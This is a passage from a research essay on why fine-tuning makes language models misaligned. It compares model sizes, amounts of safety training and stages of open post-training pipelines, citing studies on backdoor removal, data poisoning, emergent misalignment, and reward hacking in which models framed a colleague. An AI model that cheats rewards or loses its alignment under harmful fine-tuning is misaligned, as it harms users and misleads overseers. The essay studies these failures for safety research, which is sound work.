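The first figure exaggerates the difference in learning. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest only 12%, so the largest began close to the target. When Canale changed the target to halving each model's own starting rate, the advantage of size shrank by about half. The result for risky answers held up, because the models had started at similar rates. Most of the advantage came from the smaller sizes, though. There was no clear trend with size when he trained the models not to echo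 the user's opinions, and removing a planted backdoor with a known trigger took 128 to 256 examples at every size.

A developer may not train every size on the same amount of data. It could instead train each one until it passes the same safety test, which would often take fewer examples for the larger model. The sizes would then behave similarly on the test, but they may not have learned the behaviour equally deeply. The reports on Google's Gemma models don't make clear whether Google's training was closer to using equal data or to training each size to the same test result. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one approach for the whole family, with filtered pretraining data followed by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also explains that Google relied on thorough testing of the more capable models for assurance about the less capable ones, so the sizes may not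 have had equally careful safety checks.

### Small models that learned from large ones

Gemma 2, the family with the reversed trend, is the clearest case where the sizes were trained differently. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google trained the 27-billion-parameter model in the normal way, to predict the next token of real text, but trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models to match the probabilities that a larger model gave to each possible next token. The table compares the three sizes, using base checkpoints for the knowledge scores and chat checkpoints for the safety scores.

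| | 2 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 2 trillion tokens | 8 trillion tokens | 13 trillion tokens |
| Pretraining method | Distillation | Distillation | Next-token prediction |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 52.2% | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| Safety against GPT-4o, in the judgement of human raters | 57.5% | 57.8% | 55.0% |

The safety scores are the share of comparisons that the model won, with ties counting half. They are nearly equal, so higher initial scores probably don't explain why the larger Gemma 2 models resisted poisoning. Google's post-training data combined real and synthetic requests, and a larger model wrote most of the answers. Google's report doesn't give the number of safety examples for any size.

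Distillation can change how well safety training survives later fine-tuning. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tested this with student models of 1.7, 3 and 8 billion parameters. At the smallest size, some students learned from a teacher that got its safety training in post-training. Attacks on these students succeeded 1.78% of the time on average before fine-tuning and 15.82% afterwards, which was worse than for a model that had gone through safety post-training directly. Students did best when the teacher's safety came from pretraining and the teacher corrected the students' own answers. Distillation could therefore make the smaller models in a family more or less fragile, depending on the method. Google used a mixture of methods for Gemma 2, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

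Bowen and colleagues' guess about distillation is therefore plausible but untested. The simplest test would be to train a 2-billion-parameter model with and without distillation, give both versions the same post-training, and then poison both. Pruning, which makes a small model by deleting parts of a larger one, should be tested the same way.

The table also shows why parameter count is a poor stand-in for capability. From 2 to 9 billion parameters, the MMLU score rises by 19 points, but from 9 to 27 billion it rises by only 4. If harm depended on capability, a plot of harm against log size would bend sharply, and a straight line would fit it badly. Canale recommends fitting the trend against training compute and a capability score as well as parameter count.

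### Different starting points

Models of different sizes in the same family often behave differently before any attack. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Gemma 3 gave unsafe answers 6.2% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models often added an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content anyway, while the smallest refused.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports a different pattern, in which the Gemma models became safer with size while the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families became less safe. The paper warns that the models' training data and safety methods aren't comparable. The two results for Gemma conflict, perhaps because the tests use different prompts or attacks. A researcher therefore can't assume that the starting levels are equal or rely on someone else's results for the difference, and has to measure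 them with the same questions as the main experiment.

A model's behaviour in such tests is also weak evidence of how easily its alignment can be undone. Two models that refuse every request have the same starting score, even though one might start complying after ten harmful examples and the other only after a thousand.

### A fixed LoRA rank

The harmful dose may also vary with size. Bowen and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning would probably give similar results to LoRA, partly because LoRA trains a roughly constant share of parameters across models. But that share varied in Canale's experiments. At rank 16, which Bowen and colleagues also used, the adapter held just under 2% of the parameters of the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.3% of the largest.

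If training a smaller share of the weights makes for a weaker attack, the true size trend is steeper than Bowen and colleagues measured. But the share may not matter much, since Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model with a rank-1 adapter on a single layer. When they trained all the weights, Qwen-14B reached 36% misalignment after one pass through the data, while Gemma-3-12B needed three passes to reach 10%, so Gemma's resistance isn't just a side effect of LoRA. Neither result shows whether the size trend would change if the share were the same at every size. A researcher could check by repeating the smaller half of a size series with full fine-tuning, or by raising the rank in proportion to the width of the model's layers.

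### What a within-family slope identifies

A within-family slope measures the total effect of choosing a larger model from that family, including the effect of any differences in how the developer made each size. A company choosing between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions needs only this total effect. Unlike a comparison of unrelated models, a within-family comparison also removes differences between developers.

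It doesn't measure the effect of capability with alignment training held fixed. If the two effects simply add up, the slope is

β = c + a × d

where c is the effect of size at a fixed level of alignment, d is how much more deeply aligned a model becomes with each unit of ln N, and a is how much each unit of alignment adds to susceptibility. Take Bowen and colleagues' slope of 0.063 and suppose, for illustration, that d is 0.5. If alignment makes models more fragile, with a = 0.1, then 0.05 of the slope comes from alignment and only 0.013 from size. If alignment protects them, with a = −0.1, the effect of size is 0.113, almost twice the measured slope. Regression within families can't tell these apart, because it never observes a or d. A negative slope such as Gemma 2's is just as ambiguous. It could come from more effective protection in the larger models or from fragile small ones.

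Fitting the same slope to the base checkpoints helps separate the effect of size from that of post-training, because these checkpoints have had no post-training, although their pretraining text may contain some safety material. The earlier results from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In Qwen3, the harmfulness score after attack rose by 0.07 from the 0.6-billion-parameter base model to the 8-billion one, and by 0.14 between the post-trained versions. In Llama 3, it rose by 0.16 from the 1-billion base model to the 8-billion one, but by only 0.02 between the post-trained versions. Post-training seems to have steepened the size trend in Qwen3 and nearly flattened it in Llama 3. This is only weak evidence, because it compares single models under strong attacks that leave little room for variation. But larger base models also complied more, or at least gave better harmful answers,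 so alignment training is unlikely to explain all of the size trend.

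## Varying safety training at a fixed model size

To separate the effect of safety training from the effect of size, a researcher can take one checkpoint, give copies of it different amounts of safety training, and attack every copy in the same way. The copies share their size, architecture and pretraining, so a difference in susceptibility must come from the safety training, from something else that the safety training changed, or from chance. Comparing models of different sizes can't separate the two effects, because the developer decided how to train each model and larger models may absorb more from the same training.

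### The procedure

1. Start from one checkpoint that follows instructions but has had as little safety training as possible.
2. Choose the amounts in advance (none, some and much), and draw the smaller sets of safety examples from the larger ones.
3. Add harmless filler to each set so that every copy trains on the same number of tokens for the same number of steps.
4. Train each copy at least three times with different random seeds.
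5. Test the copies before the attack. They should differ in alignment but not in benchmark scores, within a margin chosen beforehand, such as two points.
6. Fine-tune every copy on the same harmful data and on a matched benign control, then compute the drift and the excess.

An invented recipe could look like this.

| Copy | Safety examples | Harmless filler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
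| Some | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Much | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Without the filler, the copy with the most safety data would also be the copy that trained longest, and longer training changes a model whatever the data contains. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices, and another on 230,000 documents about AIs that make bad ones. A third copy skipped this stage. On tests of chat behaviour, both copies with extra training scored at least as well as the third. If OpenAI had compared only the first and third copies, the improvement would have seemed to come from the good documents, although the bad ones also produced it. A fourth copy, trained on the same amount of unrelated text, would have shown whether the gain came from reading about AI or just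 from more training.

The filler should be mixed in with the safety examples. Harmless fine-tuning after safety training can erode its effects, so filler at the end would act as a weak attack. Counting tokens instead of examples also makes sense, because refusals are usually much shorter than helpful answers.

Because the total is fixed, adding safety data means removing filler, so the "much" copy above gets half as much practice at ordinary requests as the "none" copy. One way to check whether this matters is to train an extra copy on 10,000 safety examples and the full 20,000 filler examples. If it responds to the attack like the "much" copy, the missing practice probably made little difference.

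### Why the researcher should set the amount

A released model's capability, age and expected number of users are possible confounders, because each can influence how much safety training the developer gives it. A regression across released models can adjust for capability only as well as benchmarks measure it, and it can't adjust for things nobody recorded, such as how carefully a team filtered its data. When a researcher assigns different amounts of safety training to copies of one checkpoint, neither these confounders nor ones nobody has thought of can influence which copy gets more.

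The design also changes fewer things at once than a comparison of base and chat checkpoints, which differ in instruction-following, chat format and ability as well as safety. It can also estimate how much each unit of alignment changes susceptibility, which a size series leaves unknown. Suppose the "much" copy scores 40 points better than the "none" copy on an alignment test before the attack, and its excess misalignment afterwards is 8 points smaller. Each point of alignment then removes about 0.2 points of excess misalignment. This calculation assumes that the safety data affected susceptibility only through the alignment that the test measures.

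That assumption fails if the safety data also changed capability, which can happen even when the experimenter assigns the amounts of data. Capability would then be a mediator, and adjusting for it statistically can reintroduce confounding. It is more reliable to change the training recipe until the copies have the same capability scores.

### Different pretraining text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind on emergent misalignment. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text (midtraining). The models differed only in what this text contained about AI. To test them, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions, each putting an AI in a difficult situation with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. They wrote the added documents about AI to match about two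 thirds of the questions and used the rest to test whether the effect spread.

| Model | Change to the training text | Misaligned choices on matching questions | Misaligned choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | Other web text in place of most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment upsampled | About 1% extra documents on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
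| Alignment upsampled | About 1% extra documents on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same total amount of text, because the researchers replaced each document they removed with another from the rest of the collection. The two upsampled models make an even better comparison, because they had equal amounts of extra text about the same kinds of situation, and the texts differed in what the AI in them chose to do.

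All four models then went through identical post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples. This narrowed the gaps but did not close them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the alignment-upsampled model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the unfiltered model 34%.

Finally, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice that Turner and colleagues had used in their size series. All four became emergently misaligned on all three datasets, and none consistently did better than the others, even though their alignment had differed greatly before this fine-tuning.

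Whether the well-aligned model was more susceptible depends on the measure. As an invented example, if it and the unfiltered model both ended at 60% misalignment on the researchers' own questions, the well-aligned model would have risen by 51 points and the unfiltered one by 26. The well-aligned model would then look about twice as fragile by change, though the two would be equal by final rate. A benign control might not settle this. When the researchers fine-tuned the four models on 728 million tokens of harmless code and multiple-choice questions, each stayed at about the same level of misalignment as before. The final rates are still evidence about the two versions of the alignment explanation. If the attack had inverted the model's alignment, the best-aligned model should have ended up worse than the rest, and Tice and colleagues describe no such pattern. Their result looks more like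 the harmful data overriding the models' earlier alignment.

Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, so each model was pretrained only once, and there is no way to tell how much two identical runs would differ. All of the models were trained on the 150,000 safety examples, so the experiment lacks a true "none" copy. The text about AI changed the models' predictions of how an AI would behave, which is different from training them to refuse.

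Starting from a finished base model would take less compute, making it practical to train several copies at each amount of safety training and attack them all. In one such test, the finished unfiltered base model was trained on another 1 billion tokens, half of them documents about well-behaved AI and half repeated midtraining text. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout.

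Kyle O'Brien, one of the co-authors, has described modestly positive results from follow-up work on training that explains misaligned behaviour away. Edward James Young reports a related experiment with a 120-billion-parameter model, in which documents about AIs that misbehave only in a specially marked mode influenced where misalignment later appeared. So pretraining text can change how a model generalizes from harmful data, even though general examples of good behaviour didn't do so reliably.

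### Helpful-only and safety-trained models

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o with a helpful-only version that never had safety training, which is the closest thing to a "none" copy of a large commercial model. To make this version, OpenAI removed safety-related requests and refusals from the post-training data, then trained the model to answer every request.

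The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each request. They fine-tuned both versions on these sets and on secure and insecure code, then scored each version's responses to 44 unrelated prompts. The correct answers served as the benign control.

Before fine-tuning, the helpful-only model scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as harmful replies to a vulnerable user. After training on wrong answers, the helpful-only and safety-trained models both became highly misaligned, to a similar degree. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training made no meaningful difference.

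Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini and a helpful-only version of it for wrong answers in four subjects, and the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the original. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. A model that rarely gives harmful advice will rarely be rewarded for it, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies the harmful answers.

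The two versions of o3-mini may also have had different amounts of training, because the researchers kept the latest checkpoint of each that was still mostly coherent. Comparing the versions at equal training steps, and at equal skill on the bad task, would show whether safety training slowed the attack or limited how far the behaviour spread.

Helpful-only models aren't quite models with zero safety training, because they are trained to answer everything, which discourages refusal rather than just leaving refusal training out. If training a model to answer everything makes it easier to corrupt and the missing safety training makes it harder to corrupt, the two effects could cancel and produce the similar results seen in GPT-4o. A third version, trained neither to refuse nor to answer everything, would test this. Comparing only two levels of safety training also can't show whether a moderate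 amount has a different effect from a large one.

Even so, the supervised result is strong evidence against the idea that safety training is the main reason GPT-4o is prone to emergent misalignment.

### Different amounts of preference data

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of alignment data in *LoX*, a paper mainly about a defence that exaggerates the weight changes made by alignment. They aligned Llama-2-7B using preference optimization on 22,500, 32,800, 45,000 or 65,600 examples from a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They also tested these four models without the defence, and after alignment each gave harmful answers to at most 1 of 100 dangerous requests. After harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, the rates were 53%, 32%, 36% and 15%, respectively.

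More alignment data therefore seems to have made refusals harder to erode, although 100 requests are too few to distinguish 32% from 36%. The paper also reports 33%, 47% and 53% in different places for the model with the least alignment data, after what appears to be the same fine-tuning.

For the smallest and largest amounts, the researchers tried other kinds of fine-tuning and repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B. The table shows the share of dangerous requests that got a harmful answer after fine-tuning, without the defence.

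| Model | Alignment examples | School mathematics | General instructions | Identity shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 | 47% | 69% | 69% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65,600 | 11% | 32% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 22,500 | 12% | 80% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 65,600 | 22% | 69% | 37% |

Identity shifting uses ten examples that train a model to be completely obedient, so it is the only deliberate attack in the table. Llama with more alignment data held up much better against the two harmless datasets but worse against the attack. Mistral showed smaller differences, mostly in the opposite direction. For the attack, the paper also reports the three runs behind each average. Llama's 15-point gap is borderline because its margin of error is also about 15 points. The runs for Mistral with more alignment data varied so widely (68%, 0% and 42%) that their average is almost meaningless.

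Llama's results on harmless data are the opposite of the rebound that Ji and colleagues reported, in which more deeply aligned models returned to their old behaviour faster. But alignment may not be the cause. Every Llama model went through its data three times in batches of 128, with no filler to equalise training length, so the smallest set (22,500 examples) gave about 530 training steps and the largest about 1,540. The model with the most data was also more helpful before any attack, scoring 2.08 out of 5 compared with 1.36 for the model with the least. Some of its extra robustness could come from longer training or from being better at answering in general. The researchers could test this by training the model with the least data for another 1,000 steps on harmless preference pairs.

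### Safety in pretraining, followed by harmful data

*Can Native Safety Travel?* compares two 1.7-billion-parameter models that received the same safety post-training. SafeLM's pretraining text also included safety material, such as refusals and harmful web pages rewritten in a safer form. After harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, the standard model's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.6% to 14.2%, while SafeLM's rose from 0.2% to 0.8%.

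The researchers then mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and tested the models on 500 unsafe questions. The standard model gave harmful answers to 38.4% of the questions after training on mathematics alone and 57.4% when a tenth of the data was harmful. SafeLM gave harmful answers to 23.2% when a fifth of the data was harmful and 40.8% when two fifths was, which is close to the standard model's rate after mathematics alone.

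SafeLM is a much weaker model than the standard one, averaging 27.4% on four benchmarks compared with 48.0%. The capability explanation predicts that a weaker model will learn less from harmful data, so SafeLM's apparently strong protection could be due to its lower capability.

The ability gap between SafeLM and the standard model probably didn't come from the safety text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens each, introducing safety text at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Average benchmark scores stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%, and the model that had safety text from the start scored highest. On school mathematics, the model with no safety text scored 4.9%, close to SafeLM's 5.3%, while the standard model scored 31.8%. The standard model probably had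 more or better pretraining, so the pair is more like two different released models than two copies that differ only in safety text.

Sam and colleagues' four models are the better comparison, but they were fine-tuned only on harmless data. Under ordinary sampling, the models that got safety text after the first 20% of training kept their safety best. An obvious next step would be to fine-tune the same four models on harmful data.

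A different kind of safety data also protected a model against harmful fine-tuning. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every hundred words or so of text in both pretraining and post-training. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model, a standard one and SafeLM all refused nearly every direct harmful request before fine-tuning. After either harmless or harmful fine-tuning, the model trained with verdicts gave harmful answers less often than the standard one. It produces verdicts while answering and stops when it detects something unsafe, so its resistance may come from this built-in monitor rather than from deeper alignment.

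### Safety data that costs ability

Tice and colleagues tested the models on seven capability benchmarks after post-training. The unfiltered model averaged 49% and the alignment-upsampled model 45%. Most of the loss came from two tests of everyday reasoning and simple science, where scores fell by 11 points each. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions barely changed. The researchers think part of the drop is due to chance, because changing the order of the training data can shift scores, but they lacked the resources for the repeat runs needed to measure how much.

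If susceptibility depends on ability, a drop of this size could make the best-aligned model look slightly more robust than it is. To check, a researcher can train another copy without safety data and on fewer useful examples, with the number chosen so that its score matches the lower one. If that copy is as susceptible as the more capable one, the drop probably doesn't matter.

Li and colleagues found an extreme case in an artificial test world. They pretrained small models on invented facts about which drugs cause which effects, and counted explanations of how to cause a harmful effect as unsafe. When they removed only the unsafe explanations from pretraining, the model still gave them 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning, because it could work them out from the remaining facts. Removing every mention of harmful effects cut that rate to nearly zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions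 fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. That model was robust only because it lacked the knowledge, which isn't the same as being well aligned.

### Copies that all start at zero

Once a model refuses every test question, more safety training can't improve its score. Perin and colleagues' four Llama models all started at 0% or 1% and ended up between 15% and 53%, so the initial test missed large differences between them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a larger gap. The StrongREJECT scores of two 8-billion-parameter models rose from 0.08 and 0.09 to 0.91 and 0.83 after harmless fine-tuning, while Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12.

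The floor makes it hard to confirm that "some" and "much" safety training produced different levels of alignment. It also makes the estimate of how much each point of alignment matters unreliable, because the calculation divides by the measured difference in alignment, which is almost zero. The researcher can use harder questions or measure the probability that the model begins its answer with a refusal, which can keep changing after the refusal rate has reached 100%. The researcher can also include smaller amounts of safety data, so that at least two copies are still above the floor.

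A very strong attack creates the same problem at the other end, as happened when Hossain and colleagues searched for each model's worst case.

### Amount, kind and size

The number of safety examples is a poor guide to how aligned a model is. Sam and colleagues found that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of safety text. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI was more misaligned than the unfiltered model before post-training, but less misaligned afterward. They suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

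Models can also learn different things from the same safety data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand. Adding refusal training to one copy of a model tests only the effect of refusals. Training a model to be honest, or not to seek power, might affect its susceptibility to misalignment differently, so each kind of safety training needs to be tested separately, at several amounts.

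Results from a small model may not apply to a large one. When OpenAI tried Tice and colleagues' documents on its larger model, the effect on the original questions was smaller, and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks it mostly disappeared from the chat tests and tests of AI agents. Schreiber and Goldstein report that emergent misalignment is more severe in larger models, so alignment data that makes no difference at 6.9 billion parameters could still matter at several hundred billion. Finding out requires repeating the whole series at a second size.

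### What a null result would and would not show

If the copies clearly differ in alignment before the attack, but have equal ability and show the same excess misalignment afterwards, that would be good evidence that this kind of safety training, in these amounts, doesn't drive susceptibility to this attack at this model size. It would weaken the alignment explanation for emergent misalignment, but it wouldn't show that capability is the cause, because capability never changed. Something else that differs between released models, such as pretraining data or architecture, could still be responsible.

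The two studies so far found no clear effect of alignment on emergent misalignment after supervised fine-tuning, but both have limitations. Tice and colleagues had only one run per model and no copy without safety post-training, and Wang and colleagues' helpful-only model had been trained to answer everything. The results are more convincing together than separately because the studies used different models and varied alignment in very different ways.

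A null result can also mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. If repeated runs of the same attack have a standard deviation of 5 points and each copy has three runs, the difference between two copies has a margin of error of about 11 points. With ten runs each, it is about 5. The researcher should decide beforehand how small an effect would be negligible, and conclude that there is no meaningful effect only if the whole margin of error lies inside that range. An average can also hide effects that cancel, for instance if safety training makes the model learn the bad task more slowly but makes the behaviour spread further once learned.

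The conclusion also depends on which questions are in the test. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still gave many on two of the eight questions when the prompt included a coding instruction. If heavier safety training mainly teaches a model to behave well in ordinary conversation, copies given different amounts of it could look equally safe on standard questions but differ greatly on questions that resemble the harmful data.

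## Comparing successive stages of an open post-training pipeline

Using checkpoints that a developer has already saved takes less compute than training several copies of a model on different amounts of safety data. If the developer releases the model after each stage of post-training, a researcher can attack every checkpoint and see where susceptibility rises or falls. Comparing only the base and chat checkpoints would show the total effect of post-training but not how much each stage contributed.

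### What an open pipeline provides

Most developers of downloadable models publish the final chat checkpoint and sometimes the base model. As Yang notes in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), most releases include nothing in between. A fully open release adds the training data, the code and a checkpoint after each stage. The best-known fully open releases come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a release of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, along with the code, datasets, checkpoints and logs needed to reproduce them. Ai2's Tülu 3 is open only from post-training onwards, because it starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. For OLMo 3, Ai2 even published the individual preferred and rejected answers from preference optimization.

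A researcher needs only the checkpoints to attack the model from each stage. If the data and code are available too, the researcher can count the safety examples in a stage and rerun the stage without them.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the exact names of most of the Ai2 checkpoints, and *Represented but misread* (2026) lists those of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model. In the table, SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and DPO for direct preference optimization, the preference optimization method all four pipelines use.

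| Pipeline | Sizes with stage checkpoints (billions of parameters) | Stages after the base |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8, 70, 405 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 7, 32 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, a final alignment stage |

### The OLMo 3 7B lineage

OLMo 3 is the most useful of these for testing susceptibility, because Ai2 post-trained one 7-billion-parameter base model in several ways. The Think branch reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct branch answers directly. Ai2 also released RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base to reinforcement learning (Ettinger et al.). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the parent model and training data of each.

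| Checkpoint | Starts from | Trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Think-SFT | Base | 2.3 million reasoning answers written by two other models |
| Think-DPO | Think-SFT | 200,000 preference pairs |
| Think (final) | Think-DPO | Reinforcement learning on 105,000 prompts |
| Instruct-SFT | Think-SFT | 2.2 million answers from more varied sources, without the reasoning |
| Instruct-DPO | Instruct-SFT | 260,000 preference pairs |
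| Instruct (final) | Instruct-DPO | The same reinforcement learning stage as Think |
| RL-Zero (several) | Base | Reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, with a different reward for each version |

Instruct-SFT starts from Think-SFT, not from the base model. Comparing Instruct-SFT with the base model therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, the first on reasoning data.

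### Attacking every released stage

1. Find out which checkpoint each one started from.
2. Fine-tune every checkpoint on the same harmful data and on a matched benign control, with the same text layout.
3. Test all the copies on questions that the base checkpoint can also answer, and compute each checkpoint's excess misalignment over its control.
4. Measure each checkpoint's benchmark scores and its misalignment before the attack.
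5. Subtract the excess of the checkpoint that each one started from:

effect of a stage = excess after the stage − excess before it

Suppose the excess is 6 points for the base model, 14 after supervised fine-tuning, 11 after preference optimization and 16 after reinforcement learning. The stage effects are then +8, −3 and +5, which add up to the 10-point difference between the base and final models.

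The estimated effects of two successive stages share a checkpoint, so an error in measuring that checkpoint shifts them in opposite directions. If the true excess after preference optimization was 14 and the measured 11 was noise, then that stage had no effect and reinforcement learning added only 2 points. Noise at a single checkpoint can therefore make one stage seem to protect the model and the next seem to harm it. The only reliable safeguard is to repeat the attack several times at each stage.

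No published study appears to have applied the same harmful fine-tuning to every released stage of a pipeline. Some have attacked OLMo 3 at only one stage. Askin and colleagues induced emergent misalignment in the final 7B Instruct model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned the same checkpoint on varying shares of harmful data. They also trained matched copies on the same prompts with refusals as answers, which would make a good extra control in a stage comparison.

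*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) is the closest attempt at this comparison. It trained OLMo 3 models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. One set of runs started from Instruct-SFT, with the cheats described in the prompt. Another started from the base model, which was trained before reinforcement learning on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the cheats and then on 100,000 ordinary instruction examples. In comparable runs, the average misalignment rate over six tests was 4.0% for the 7B model that started from Instruct-SFT and 10.0% and 12.8% for the two that started from the base model. For the 32B models, the rates were 6.4% from Instruct-SFT and 5.7% and 6.3% from the base model.

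The 7B result doesn't establish that the ready-made SFT stage protects a model, because the runs also differed in how the models learned about the cheats. Most of the gap came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. The 7B models did so 39% and 65% of the time when they started from the base and 18% of the time when they started from Instruct-SFT. A proper comparison of the stages would give both starting points the same documents and prompts.

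### What the stages did to harmful answers

Several studies have followed other behaviours through the stages, and their results show what to expect from a test of susceptibility. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve OLMo 3 7B checkpoints, without attacking them, on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Another model judged whether each final answer gave real help with the request.

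| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think-SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think (final) | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct-SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct (final) | 3.9% | 9.8% |

On SORRY-Bench, Instruct-SFT's unsafe rate is 36 points below the base model's but only 6 points below that of Think-SFT, the checkpoint it started from, so most of the improvement happened during the reasoning stage.

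Instruct-SFT, midway through the Instruct line, had the lowest unsafe rates. Preference optimization raised the unsafe rate in both branches. Reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, though not to the level of Instruct-SFT. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found the same pattern with a different method. The safety-related values of OLMo 3 7B Instruct increased during supervised fine-tuning and decreased during preference optimization.

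This makes the preference stage of the Instruct line a promising place to test the two explanations. If alignment training makes models easier to misalign, susceptibility should fall at this stage, because the model becomes less aligned. If capability does, susceptibility should rise if benchmark scores rise and hold steady if they hold steady. Supervised fine-tuning can't separate the explanations, since it improves both safety and ability. However, a model may give more unsafe answers without having lost the deeper effects of its safety training, which would weaken the test.

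The RL-Zero models vary widely in safety, but their mathematical ability is roughly the same. On SORRY-Bench, their unsafe rates ranged from 10.3% for the version rewarded for following instructions to 55.7% for the general version, which is higher than the base model's rate. Karouzos and colleagues found that RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, close to the base model's 56%. However, the instruction-following version may well have gained other abilities.

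*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a related problem in OLMo 2. Direct preference optimization (DPO) made the 7B model comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Both the SFT and the DPO checkpoint refused the same requests without the formatting instruction. The effect was stronger in the 32B model.

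But preference optimization improved OLMo 2 in another way. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested whether models gave distressed users practical help or only sympathy. The failure rate fell from 52.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 13.8% after preference optimization. A single misalignment score might hide both changes.

### Stage effects at different sizes

Post-trained models give less varied answers than their base models, and researchers have measured how much variety is lost at each stage. Yang used the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Karouzos and colleagues sampled sixteen answers to each prompt and measured how much their meanings differed. The table shows the change from each stage. Yang's figures are for one story-writing task, while those of Karouzos and colleagues are averages over fifteen tasks, given as percentages of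 the base model's variety.

| Model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor | −42.3% | −20.5% | Not included |
| OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor | −14.9% | −25.6% | Not included |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Variety of meaning | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Variety of meaning | −38% | −23% | −5% |

In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning caused about twice as large a drop as preference optimization at 7 billion parameters, but preference optimization caused the larger drop at 13 billion. A researcher who extrapolated from the 7B model to the 13B model would have identified the wrong stage as the cause of the larger drop.

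The stage with the largest effect doesn't always change with model size. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how varied models' single-word answers were. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop in variety in all three pipelines with intermediate checkpoints (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 8B). In the 32B model, variety fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44, though part of that drop comes from the base model learning to answer at all. One quirk did differ by size. When asked to pick a word, the 32B base model never chose "serendipity", but supervised fine-tuning made it a fairly common choice, and it still came up 7% of the time after preference optimization. OLMo 3 7B never chose it at any stage.

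Yang measured variety rather than susceptibility, and the reversal rests on a single task at two model sizes. Even so, it means we can't assume that the stage that makes a 7B model susceptible also does so in a much larger model.

### Why the released stages are only observational

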